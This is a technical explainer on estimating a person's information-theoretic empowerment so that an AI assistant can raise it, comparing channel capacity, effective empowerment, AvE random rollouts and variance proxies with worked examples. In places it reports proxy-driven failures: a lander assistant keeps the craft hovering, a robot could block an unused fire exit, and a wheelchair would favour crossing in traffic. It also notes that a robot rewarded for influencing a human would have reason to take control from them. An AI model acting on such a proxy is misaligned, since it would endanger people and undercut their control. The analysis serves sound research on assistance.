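# Estimating a human's empowerment so that an assistant can increase it

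## What does it mean to help someone by raising their empowerment?

Empowerment, in the technical sense, is a number that measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of signals and noise, and its inventors meant it as a general drive for organisms and robots. Other researchers have since built assistants that act to increase someone else's empowerment, usually a person's, without first working out what that person wants. To do this, the assistant has to estimate the other agent's empowerment, which is difficult.

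A person is in a corridor full of heavy boxes, and a nearby robot can move the boxes but does not know which room the person is heading for. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use a similar scene in *AvE* to distinguish two kinds of help. The robot could carry the person, which requires knowing the destination and leaves the person passive, or it could clear a path so the person can walk there themselves. Clearing the path raises the person's empowerment, and it helps whichever room they had in mind. Du and colleagues do not claim that clearing the path is always better; someone who cannot walk, for example, needs to be carried.

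### Some vocabulary, with numbers

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. A corridor of five cells containing one person and one box has 20 states, because the person can be in any of five cells and the box in any of the other four. An *action* is something an agent can do in one step, such as moving north. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as 70% for north and 30% for south. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

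*Entropy* measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2, and a certain outcome has 0. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose the person picks one of four doors at random and each door leads to a different room. The room has 2 bits of entropy before we learn which door they picked and 0 afterwards, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 bits. If all the doors instead opened onto the same lift, which stopped at a random floor, knowing the door would tell us nothing about the floor, and the mutual information would be 0.

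The mutual information depends on how the person chooses. If they always take the north door, there is no uncertainty about their choice to resolve, so the mutual information is 0 even though the building is the same. We can remove this dependence by using the *channel capacity*, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could give. If there are two doors, and a draught blows the person through the wrong one 10% of the time, the mutual information is largest when they choose both doors equally often. The capacity is therefore about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit without the draught.

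### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied channel capacity to agents. They treated the world as a channel into which an agent sends signals by acting and from which it later receives them. For a state s and a horizon of T steps, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_T) of I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s)

Here p ranges over every way of assigning probabilities to sequences of T actions, I is mutual information, and S_T is the state of the world at the end. Du and colleagues use S_T where the original definition used the agent's own sensor reading, on the grounds that control an agent can never perceive is no control from its point of view. The agent chooses the whole sequence at the start and does not react along the way, which engineers call an open loop. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still starts from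 this open-loop version, two decades after the original.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states the agent can reach. A person at a crossing who can move north, south, east or west, each into a different cell, has four possible outcomes and so log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block the north and east exits, trying either one leaves the person where they were. Three outcomes remain (south, west and staying put), and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This is the maximum mutual information over all the ways the person could divide their attempts among the four directions. If they tried each equally often, they would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58, they would have to try south a third of the time, west a third, and the two blocked exits a third in total. If all four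 exits are blocked, every move has the same result and empowerment is 0.

Clearing both boxes therefore gains the person 0.42 bits. Clearing only one gains just as much, because three open exits plus staying put also make four outcomes. If standing still is added to the list of actions, clearing the second box also adds to the gain, because an open crossing then has five outcomes and each box removes one. The gain thus depends on which actions are counted, and an assistant with the wrong list can be wrong about which boxes are worth moving.

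Counting actions would not work either, because different actions can have the same effect. Klyubin and colleagues treat such actions as one. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot can open four doors for a person. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person access to no more places than opening two usable doors with different destinations.

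The probabilities that achieve the maximum are used to score a state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that these probabilities don't predict what the human will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give an example that shows the difference between having an option and using it. An agent may score the edge of a cliff highly because it could jump, even if it never does.

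In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would likewise rather be rich, healthy and free. They call the common element preparedness. This is a plausible case for using empowerment as a proxy for someone's interests, but nothing in the formula separates options worth having from the rest. Klyubin and colleagues noted at the outset that an animal that lives in the dark and can make a flash it sees would, by this measure, keep the ability whether or not it was useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can pass over a control panel that would let a person reach all their possible goals, and prefer one with wide influence over things irrelevant to those goals.

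### Working out the goal instead

The more usual approach to assistance is goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person, estimates their goal or reward, and acts to serve it. The standard tool, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a two-player game. At the start, only the human knows the reward function, but both players know which functions are possible and how likely each is. At every step, both see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, set by the human's reward function. Du and colleagues, among others, later called this an assistance game.

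A sensible human in this game acts in a way that teaches the robot what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, and then the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.53 and a staple at 0.47, they would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot that infers a plain preference for paperclips from this then makes 90 of them, worth 47.7. If the human makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.06 less, but a robot that correctly infers that the preference is weak makes 50 of each, worth 50.

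All this depends on the robot arriving at the right belief about the person's goal, and Du and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. One is that the true goal may be missing from the candidates. Suppose the robot considers only the kitchen and the office, so it divides all its belief between them. If the person is going to the cellar and the route starts towards the kitchen, each early step makes the robot more confident that the goal is the kitchen. Watching for longer can shift belief between the two rooms but never to the cellar, so the robot may well block the cellar door with its boxes.

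Or the person may not be noisily rational. In this common model, people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. Suppose a step left is worth 2 and a step right is worth 1 to someone who wants the left-hand room. Under the model, they step left 73% of the time. Someone who wants the right-hand room has the opposite values and steps left 27% of the time. A robot using this model therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the left-hand room by about 2.7 after each step left, and three steps take even odds to 20 to 1. If the person took those steps to read a noticeboard, the robot would wrongly treat them as strong evidence about which room the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) adds that people may not know their own goals, or may change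 them.

The main argument for helping someone by raising their empowerment is that the assistant doesn't have to guess their goal, so it can't guess wrong. How strong this argument is depends on the setting. In Du and colleagues' own simulations, goal inference did better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one.

### From game companions to robots

Salge and Polani date the core of the idea, a robot that looks after a human's empowerment as well as its own, to a workshop paper they wrote with Cornelius Glackin in 2014. Two years later Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had it running in a small dungeon game, where a computer-controlled companion helps the player past enemies. On each turn the companion scores every action open to it by

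0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

and takes the best. Each term is an expected value, since the companion cannot be sure what the player will do, and each looks two moves ahead. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, in other words how much the companion could affect what the player perceives. The three authors found the weights by trial and error.

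The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player because a dead player has no empowerment, though nobody had programmed it to protect anyone. Maximizing only its own empowerment would have kept it out of a narrow corridor, where most moves lead nowhere, but the transfer term led it to follow the player in. The formula needed two changes. A companion that looked two moves ahead ignored attacks on a player with health to spare, because the player would not die within those two moves. The first change made actions fail more often as health fell. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The second change removed such fatal actions from its model of the player.

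This is thin evidence. Guckelsberger and colleagues built a few scenes, described what happened in them, and left whether people enjoy such a companion to future work. In their follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), they expect the policy to behave sensibly in any game where progress brings more options. They also reverse the policy to create enemies that lower the player's empowerment.

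Salge and Polani applied the idea to robots, as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation, the human's empowerment replaces protection of the human, and the human's influence on what the robot senses replaces something like obedience. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks the human's path but doesn't harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and the human is near enough to get past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the human, because the robot is then in the way. Their transfer term measures influence from human to robot, the opposite direction from the game companion's. They argue that two agents cannot both fully control the same thing, and that a robot rewarded for influencing the human would have a reason to take control away from the human.

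Salge and Polani call these scenarios proof-of-principle and acknowledge that the horizon is short. Looking a few steps ahead is enough to anticipate a bullet or a fall into a pit, but not to assess a rule that restricts people's freedom somewhat now to spare them damage much later. They give environmental policy as an example of such a rule.

### The estimation problem

In a simulation, the programmer can give the robot the rules of the world and a list of the actions the human can take. Outside a simulation, as Salge and Polani admit, the robot has to distinguish the human from the surroundings and know which actions the human can take, how the human perceives the world, and what the human's body can do.

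An agent can estimate its own empowerment more easily than an assistant can estimate a human's, because the agent can try its own actions. The assistant sees only the actions the human chooses to take, so if a person never tries the east exit, the assistant has no record of whether it works. The assistant may also be wrong about which actions the human has, and at the crossing that mistake alone changed the answer. It often has no simulator to show what would have happened if the human had acted differently.

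Even with perfect knowledge, calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a distribution over action sequences and adjusts it repeatedly until the mutual information stops rising. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million, for each state. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged the algorithm unsuitable for use while a robot is operating, and Du and colleagues found the approximations available in 2020 too slow for training with people.

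So assistants work with stand-ins. Some aim at what the human could do, as the classical definition does. Myers and colleagues measure what they call effective empowerment, the mutual information under the actions the human actually tends to take. There are four main families:

- Rollout diversity, the method of Du and colleagues' AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), runs random actions forward from a state and measures how widely the end points scatter.
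- State counting tallies the states that the person could reach within a set number of steps.
- Contrastive estimators, such as Myers and colleagues' ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), learn from recorded behaviour to tell the real future of an action from a mismatched one, and derive the human's influence from what they have learned.
- Language-model estimators, for assistants that write text or code, take the probability a language model gives to the person's next words as a sign of how much the person still has to decide.

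## Should the estimate cover what the human could do or what the human does?

Capacity and effective empowerment differ only in how they assume the person chooses. Let A be the person's next action in state s, and let S⁺ be a state some time later. For a single action, the capacity is

C(s) = max over q of I(A ; S⁺ | s), where A follows q

and q ranges over every way of choosing the action. Effective empowerment has no maximum:

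I_H(s) = I(A ; S⁺ | s), where A follows π_H

Here π_H is the person's own policy. Since π_H is one of the candidates for q, effective empowerment is at most the capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this bound also holds when a person acts for several steps and reacts to events along the way.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use channel capacity, as in the original definition, although plain mutual information is easier to compute. They wanted to measure an agent's influence before anyone had written a controller for it, so they had no usual behaviour on which to base the mutual information. Treating all actions as equally likely can understate the agent's influence when many actions do the same thing. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, the mutual information under equal probabilities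 is about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit, the right figure for two distinct outcomes.

An assistant is in a different position, because the person already has habits. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues choose effective empowerment because the assistant only has samples of how the person currently behaves, not of the better strategies they might adopt. They also count this as an advantage, since it should help the person reach the states they want and not simply all states. Their version considers one action at a time and looks a random number of steps ahead, about ten on average with a discount factor of 0.9. They then add up the results over an episode:

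E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Here π_R is the robot's policy and γ is the discount factor. The sum gives the robot a reason to help the person reach situations where their actions will matter later, even if they matter little now. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses effective empowerment because it is easier to compute.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) also use it in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, with a sequence of H actions instead of one. They state that AvE measured the same thing, but Du and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity, and Myers and colleagues list AvE among the methods concerned with the highest possible influence. AvE's random actions don't necessarily match the person's habits or the best they could do.

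Yang and colleagues' example also fits the capacity better than it fits their formula. Two agents are in separate locked rooms, and only one has a key. They give that agent the higher effective empowerment, even if it never chooses to leave. Under their formula, though, a key that the agent never uses adds nothing.

### Four doors

A hall has four doors, each leading to a different room. The person takes the first door with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Every door always leads to its own room, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the person's choice:

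0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) = 0.043 + 0.199 ≈ 0.24 bits

The capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which the person would reach by using all four doors equally often.

Suppose a robot now stacks boxes in front of the three rarely used doors. The person can see which doors are blocked and has to leave by the fourth. Only one outcome remains, so capacity falls from 2 bits to zero and effective empowerment falls from 0.24 bits to zero. If stacking the boxes there gained the person half a bit somewhere else, a robot maximising effective empowerment would do it, but a robot maximising capacity would not.

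The table adds two other cases. It assumes that the person spreads their choices over the remaining doors in the same proportions as before.

| Doors blocked | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.24 |
| One rarely used door | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| The favourite door | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| All three rarely used doors | 0 | 0 |

Blocking the favourite door multiplies effective empowerment by more than six, because the person now divides their visits evenly among three rooms they hardly ever wanted, which makes their choice informative. A robot that also counted later steps might find a loss there, but the one-step formula doesn't distinguish a person with more control from one who has lost a preferred option and become harder to predict.

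A fully predictable person scores zero no matter how free they are, because the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses this upper bound in its estimate.

How predictable someone is depends on what the assistant already knows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the person's goal as an unknown random quantity. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the four rooms, and the person always walks straight to it. The mutual information is 0 for an observer who knows the goal, because the choice of door is certain, and 2 bits for an observer who doesn't, because all four doors are equally likely. A decisive person can therefore have high effective empowerment, as long as they want different things on different days and the assistant's description of the state doesn't reveal the goal.

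### Where the gap comes from

An exact formula for the difference between the two measures uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. D(P ‖ Q) is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) usually differ, so the KL divergence isn't a true distance.

Let P_a be the distribution of later states after action a, and let P_H be the average of these distributions under the person's policy. Mutual information is the average divergence between the two:

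I_H = Σ π_H(a) D(P_a ‖ P_H)

If we measure the divergences from some other distribution R instead, each one changes by the average of log₂(P_H/R) under P_a. Averaging over the person's actions turns P_a into P_H, so the total change is D(P_H ‖ R):

Σ π_H(a) D(P_a ‖ R) = I_H + D(P_H ‖ R)

Now let q* be a distribution over actions that achieves the capacity, and take R to be P*, the distribution of later states under q*. Beigi (2016), in *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels*, sets out a short proof that D(P_a ‖ P*) equals C for every action that q* uses and is at most C for every other action. Rearranging gives

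C − I_H = D(P_H ‖ P*) + Σ π_H(a) [C − D(P_a ‖ P*)]

The divergence D(P_H ‖ P*) measures how far the person's usual futures are from those that the best strategy would produce. The sum is never negative, and only actions that q* leaves out can contribute to it. There may be several choices of q*, but Beigi's proof shows that they all lead to the same P*.

With the four doors, q* uses each door a quarter of the time, so the sum is zero. The divergence is

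0.97 × log₂(0.97/0.25) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.25) = 1.897 − 0.139 = 1.758 bits

This matches 2 − 0.242, so the whole gap comes from the person's uneven use of the doors.

The sum matters, for example, in a faulty lift with three buttons. The first button takes the person to floor 1 with probability 0.8 and to floors 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. The second does the same with floors 1 and 2 swapped. The third leads to floors 1 and 2 with probability 0.4 each and to floor 3 with probability 0.2. The capacity is 0.447 bits, and under q* the person presses the first two buttons equally often and never the third. A person who always presses the third button has an effective empowerment of 0, so the gap is the full 0.447 bits. The divergence contributes 0.064 bits of this and the sum contributes 0.383 bits.

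The third button is the best one for reaching floor 3, since it doubles the chance of getting there. But removing it does not lower the capacity, because q* assigns it zero probability. So even an assistant that preserves the capacity could remove a useful option.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that, apart from special cases, an agent that learns skills without a reward by maximising mutual information ends up with no more distinct skills than there are states. The number of behaviours that are best for some goal can be exponentially larger.

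### Empowerment as the size of a shape

Myers and colleagues also give a geometric picture of empowerment. With three possible later states, we can draw any probability distribution over them as a point in a triangle. A corner means one state is certain, and the centre means all three are equally likely. Four states need a tetrahedron, and the general term for these figures is a simplex.

Each action the person might take leads to a distribution over later states, which is one point in this picture. By mixing actions, the person can produce any distribution inside the shape that these points span, and empowerment is the size of that shape. If two actions have the same effect, their points coincide. If a robot moves an obstacle so that one action leads somewhere new, that action's point moves outwards and the shape grows.

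By size, Myers and colleagues mean the KL divergence from the average to the furthest point. Their Remark 3.1 equates this with the mutual information:

I(A ; S⁺ | s) = max over a of D(P_a ‖ P_H)

This is correct at capacity. As Eysenbach and colleagues explain, the distribution that maximises mutual information minimises the distance from the average to the furthest point. Every action it uses is then equally far from the average, so the mean divergence equals the largest. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes the capacity as the "radius" of the family of distributions. With four doors used equally often, the average is at the centre of the tetrahedron and every corner is 2 bits away.

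But the equality doesn't hold in general, because mutual information is the mean divergence, and the mean can be far below the maximum. With the person's actual habits, the average is 0.04 bits from the first corner and 6.6 bits from each of the others. Weighting these divergences by how often the person uses each door gives an effective empowerment of 0.24 bits. Remark 3.1 would give 6.6 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot exceed the capacity, and 6.6 bits is more than three times the capacity.

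The two figures can also move in opposite directions. If the person takes each of the three rare doors only once in 10,000 visits, effective empowerment falls to about 0.004 bits and the largest divergence rises to 13.3 bits.

This error affects the interpretation of ESR more than the method. Myers and colleagues train their assistant on a reward computed from an average of log ratios, as mutual information requires, not from a maximum. But the picture of a growing shape can mislead readers about what the assistant is rewarded for doing. Opening a door that the person never uses makes the shape larger but doesn't change their effective empowerment.

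The shape also depends partly on habit, because only the current action varies from point to point, and afterwards the person follows their usual policy. The shape would leave out a room that the person could reach only by doing two things in a row that they never do.

### Protecting options or serving habits

The best argument for capacity is that people need options they don't use. Someone may work in a building for years without opening the fire exit, and their effective empowerment would be the same if a robot piled boxes against it. Past behaviour doesn't show whether the person will never want the exit or just hasn't needed it yet. Capacity includes the exit either way, so a robot that maximises capacity has a reason to leave the exit clear if it leads somewhere no other door does.

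However, capacity also counts options that the person can't use in practice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that capacity leaves out bounded rationality, the limits on what people know and can work out. Suppose a door has a keypad, and only one of the million six-digit codes opens it. The capacity is 1 bit, because one code opens the door and the others leave it shut. A person who doesn't know the code and guesses at random has an effective empowerment of about 0.00002 bits.

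The arithmetic is the same as in Jung and colleagues' example of 100 actions, but here the low figure is the sensible one. An assistant that maximises capacity gains nothing by telling the person the code, since the capacity is already 1 bit, whereas one that maximises effective empowerment gains almost 1 bit if the person then opens the door about half the time.

Effective empowerment is also a better guide than capacity when the robot must choose between useful jobs. Suppose boxes block all four doors in the hall and the robot has time to clear two. The person goes to the kitchen half the time and the office half the time, and never to the cellar or the attic. Clearing any two doors gives 1 bit of capacity, so a robot maximizing capacity could just as well clear the cellar and the attic. Clearing the kitchen and the office gives 1 bit of effective empowerment, while clearing the kitchen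 and the cellar gives none, because the person would always choose the kitchen. Effective empowerment works here because the person regularly chooses between two rooms. It works badly for someone with one strong habit, as the example of the blocked favourite door showed.

Either measure can conflict with the wishes of a person who wants to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. They do not want an assistant to discourage the family from having the child.

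The choice also depends on what the assistant can find out. Estimating effective empowerment requires only a record of what the person did and what followed, while estimating capacity also requires predicting what would follow from actions the person has never taken. With those predictions, capacity seems better for judging actions that might take options away from the person, especially permanently. Effective empowerment seems better for deciding which help to give first, but an assistant trained on it alone would need a separate rule to keep the fire exit clear if the person never uses it.

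## How can random rollouts stand in for a human's empowerment?

An assistant with a simulator can find out what would follow from actions the person has never taken. AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, does this with random rollouts. It starts a simulation at the current state, feeds in random actions for a fixed number of steps, records the end state, and goes back to the start for another run. The more varied the end states, the higher the score. This score becomes part of the reward that trains the assistant:

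R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human. R_original covers what the assistant should do regardless of the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the estimate of the human's empowerment, weighted by the coefficient c_emp ≥ 0. The assistant uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy with the highest total discounted reward. It doesn't need to know the human's policy, because Du and colleagues treat the human's moves as part of how the environment changes.

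The weight c_emp matters because the two terms can conflict. In the lander game that Du and colleagues used with real players, R_original rewards a successful landing, but a craft that has landed has few possible futures. When c_emp was too high, the assistant kept the craft hovering.

### Counting end states

In small grids, Du and colleagues sample 1,000 trajectories and take the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They adapted the idea from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), in which an agent in a world of blocks chooses among twelve actions and looks 15 steps ahead. The agent tries 1,000 random action sequences out of roughly 15 quadrillion and counts the different places where it ends up.

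When nothing in the world is random, capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable end states, so it can be estimated by counting the distinct end states that random rollouts reach. Random actions reach some of these states far more often than others, but that doesn't affect the count, since one visit is enough to show that a state is reachable.

With too few samples, the estimate is too low. If a random sequence leads to a given end state with probability p, then m samples find that state with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. Salge and colleagues tested a case with ten outcomes, one with probability 0.91 and nine with probability 0.01 each. By this formula, 100 samples find 6.7 of the ten on average, which gives an estimate of about 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. With 1,000 samples, practically all ten are found.

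Some end states are much rarer than that. If a person has four possible moves and wants to reach a cell ten steps north along a corridor, only one of the 4¹⁰ ten-step sequences gets them there. A thousand random rollouts have about a 0.1% chance of including that sequence, so an assistant would see almost no value in clearing the far end of the corridor, even though anyone who wanted to go there could simply walk. Salge and colleagues consider this bias an advantage, because access to a state is harder to lose when many routes lead to it. That is reasonable for an agent looking after itself, but an assistant with this bias will undervalue places that people reach only by walking there on purpose.

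Counting the distinct places where rollouts end gives the right answer for Du and colleagues' robot and its four doors. Rollouts that try the door that is too small end where they started, and two doors that lead to the same place add only one to the count. In the paper's figure, a robot that infers the wrong goal opens only a door the person doesn't want, while one that raises empowerment opens both that door and the one the person wants. The simulator must model the person's size, or the count will include the small door as a way out.

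### Why exact methods were too slow

Counting end states fails in continuous space because almost every rollout ends somewhere slightly different, so a thousand rollouts would give about a thousand end states from nearly any starting point. Capacity has a similar problem. Jung and colleagues had to add artificial noise to their simulations so that nearby end points would count as partly the same. Too little noise made every action sequence seem to have a distinct result, and too much made the results indistinguishable. They found suitable levels by trial and error.

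Their calculation uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by treating all action sequences as equally likely. For each sequence, it computes the KL divergence, in nats, from the average distribution of end states to that sequence's own distribution. It multiplies the sequence's probability by e raised to this divergence, rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive results.

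Each round compares every sequence with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. In Jung and colleagues' pendulum experiment, five possible actions at each of three steps give 125 sequences. With 200 samples per sequence, one round takes about 3.1 million operations for a single state, and they allowed up to 150 rounds. The lander game has six actions, so looking ten steps ahead would give 60 million sequences and almost four quadrillion pairs.

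Variational methods avoid comparing all the pairs by training a second model to predict from the end state which actions led there. The accuracy of its predictions gives a lower bound on the mutual information. But this model also takes time to train, and Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while a person was playing.

### Variance as a substitute

The substitute is the variance of the rollouts' end states, which is their average squared distance from the mean. In the lander game, the assistant runs ten random rollouts at each state and takes the variance of the craft's final positions. This is fast but imprecise. If the final positions follow a bell curve, a variance computed from ten of them has a typical error of about 47%, although training averages over many such estimates.

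Du and colleagues checked the substitute on a pendulum whose empowerment was already known. Both measures peak when the pendulum stands upright, where a small push either way leads to very different motions, and are comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. They compared the two measures by eye and left a rigorous study to future work. The pendulum is also an easy case, because it has one moving part and no reason to be noisier in some states than in others. In the block-moving grid, using the variance instead of the count made the simulated person take more steps but barely reduced the number of successes.

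There is a simple case in which variance ranks states correctly. If the end points follow a bell curve with total variance V, and bell-shaped noise contributes the same variance σ² everywhere, the mutual information is

I = ½ log₂(V / σ²)

A larger variance then always means more information. Du and colleagues similarly assume that the noise is equally strong in every state (homogeneous noise) and that actions cause most of the spread (a high signal-to-noise ratio). The table shows what can happen when the end points don't follow a bell curve or the noise varies. In its examples, the person moves along a line, and the possible end points are equally likely.

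| Situation | Variance (square metres) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two exits, 20 metres apart | 100 | 1 |
| Ten exits in a row, one metre apart | 8.25 | 3.3 |
| Two exits, two metres apart | 1 | 1 |
| Wind blows the person 10 metres left or right at random | 100 | 0 |

The first two rows have no noise, so they satisfy both of Du and colleagues' assumptions, yet the variance is still higher in the situation with less empowerment. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, whereas empowerment depends on how many outcomes the person can tell apart and choose between. An assistant using the variance would therefore give up ten nearby exits for two distant ones.

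In the last row, the person's actions make no difference and all the spread is noise, yet the variance is 100 times as high as with two usable exits two metres apart. An assistant maximising variance would therefore move the person into the wind. Maximising true empowerment has the opposite effect, and Salge and colleagues note that an agent doing so would avoid a local source of noise.

When Du and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer asked what a wheelchair trained this way would do at a busy road. Using the pedestrian crossing almost certainly gets the occupant to the other side, while crossing elsewhere has many possible outcomes, so the wheelchair would favour crossing in traffic because the variance is higher. The published paper acknowledges that the method is sensitive to noise that differs between states.

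The assistant could remove much of this error by running each action sequence several times, averaging its end points, and taking the variance of the averages. In the wind, these averages would all be close to zero. But ten repeats would take ten times as much computation, and the method would still rank the two distant exits above the ten nearby ones.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues model the noise explicitly in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2021). According to their project page, *Latent-GCE*, the method converts states and action sequences into a simpler learned representation and fits a linear model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. It then computes the capacity by water-filling, a standard technique that puts more of the signal into the less noisy channels. It needed fewer samples than the variational methods and trained more stably. They tested it on stabilising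 physical systems, which is a simpler problem than assisting a person.

The variance also depends on how the programmer describes the state. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000 but leaves the mutual information the same. Du and colleagues' printed algorithm also "flattens" the end states, putting all their coordinates into one list before taking the variance. If every rollout ends at the same point, the person has no influence, but the algorithm can still give a positive variance. For the point (0, 10), the list would alternate between 0 and 10 and have a variance of 25, while for (5, 5) the variance would be 0. Taking the variance of each coordinate separately and adding the results would fix this.

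With many coordinates, the ones that matter to the person can have little effect on the total. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes the related criticism that the method is hard to scale to complex states and doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals.

### The simulator and the shared controls

Both versions of AvE need a simulator that can restart from any state. Du and colleagues say the assistant doesn't know the environment's rules, but every rollout uses those rules to simulate what happens next. A computer game can serve as its own simulator. A robot in someone's home would first have to learn a model, as Jung and colleagues did for their pendulum from recorded transitions. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent may mistake a part of the world it has barely explored for a noisy one. Its estimate of capacity there would then be too low, and its estimate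 of the variance would be too high if the simulator sampled outcomes from the uncertain model.

The designer also has to choose how many steps to look ahead. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) tried AvE with horizons from 1 to 12 on two grid tasks. The assistant opened a door for another agent only at horizons of 2 to 5, and it kept out of the other agent's way only at horizons of 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked for both tasks.

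Even with a perfect simulator and a good horizon, the rollouts may measure the assistant's influence as well as the person's. In the lander game, the player and the assistant steer one craft together, each choosing from the same six commands. Du and colleagues call the empowerment of this shared system coupled. The rollouts show how widely the craft's end points can vary, but not how much of that variation the player can control.

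Suppose the craft can go left or right, to sites at −10 and +10. Random commands give end positions with a variance of 100 and two distinct end states, or 1 bit. If the assistant relays every command, the player has 1 bit of empowerment. If it replaces a random half of the commands with coin flips, the craft goes the wrong way a quarter of the time and the player has 0.19 bits. If it replaces every command, the player has none. AvE gives the same score in all three cases because its estimate depends on the current state, not on what the assistant will do with the player's next command.

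The same confusion can arise in the grid, where Du and colleagues count the end positions of the blocks as well as the person's, although only the robot can move the blocks. Suppose the blocks completely shut the person in, and the robot can leave one block in any of five places without letting the person out. Rollouts that include the robot's moves would reach five end states and give a score of 2.3 bits, all of it due to the robot. To measure only the person's influence, the assistant would have to hold its own actions fixed and vary the person's.

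## Can an assistant simply count the states it leaves within another agent's reach?

An assistant can keep its own influence out of the score by considering only where the other agent could end up, given what the assistant does. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, builds on this idea. It rewards the assistant for giving the other agent, called the leader, more choice, without the assistant knowing the leader's goals. Part of the case for this approach is a theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open. All the experiments use a program as the leader rather than a person.

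### Three measures of choice

The most direct measure, *discrete choice*, is the number of states the leader could be in n steps from now:

DC_n(s) = number of states s′ for which P(S_{t+n} = s′ | S_t = s) > 0

Here S is the leader's own state, such as its position, not the state of the whole world. A lamp the leader could switch on adds nothing to the count unless the designer includes it in the leader's state.

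Discrete choice counts every state with nonzero probability in full, however unlikely it is. In the hall with four doors, where the person takes one door 97% of the time, discrete choice is 4, and its logarithm is 2 bits, the same as the capacity. Stacking boxes in front of the three rarely used doors cuts the count to 1, so a robot maximising discrete choice has a reason to leave them clear. But the probabilities come from the person's own policy, so a fire exit the person never uses isn't counted, and the robot has no such reason to keep it clear.

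Counting gets harder as the number of states grows, and in continuous space it fails altogether. *Entropic choice* replaces the count with the entropy of the later state:

EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} | S_t = s) = −Σ P(s′ | s) log P(s′ | s)

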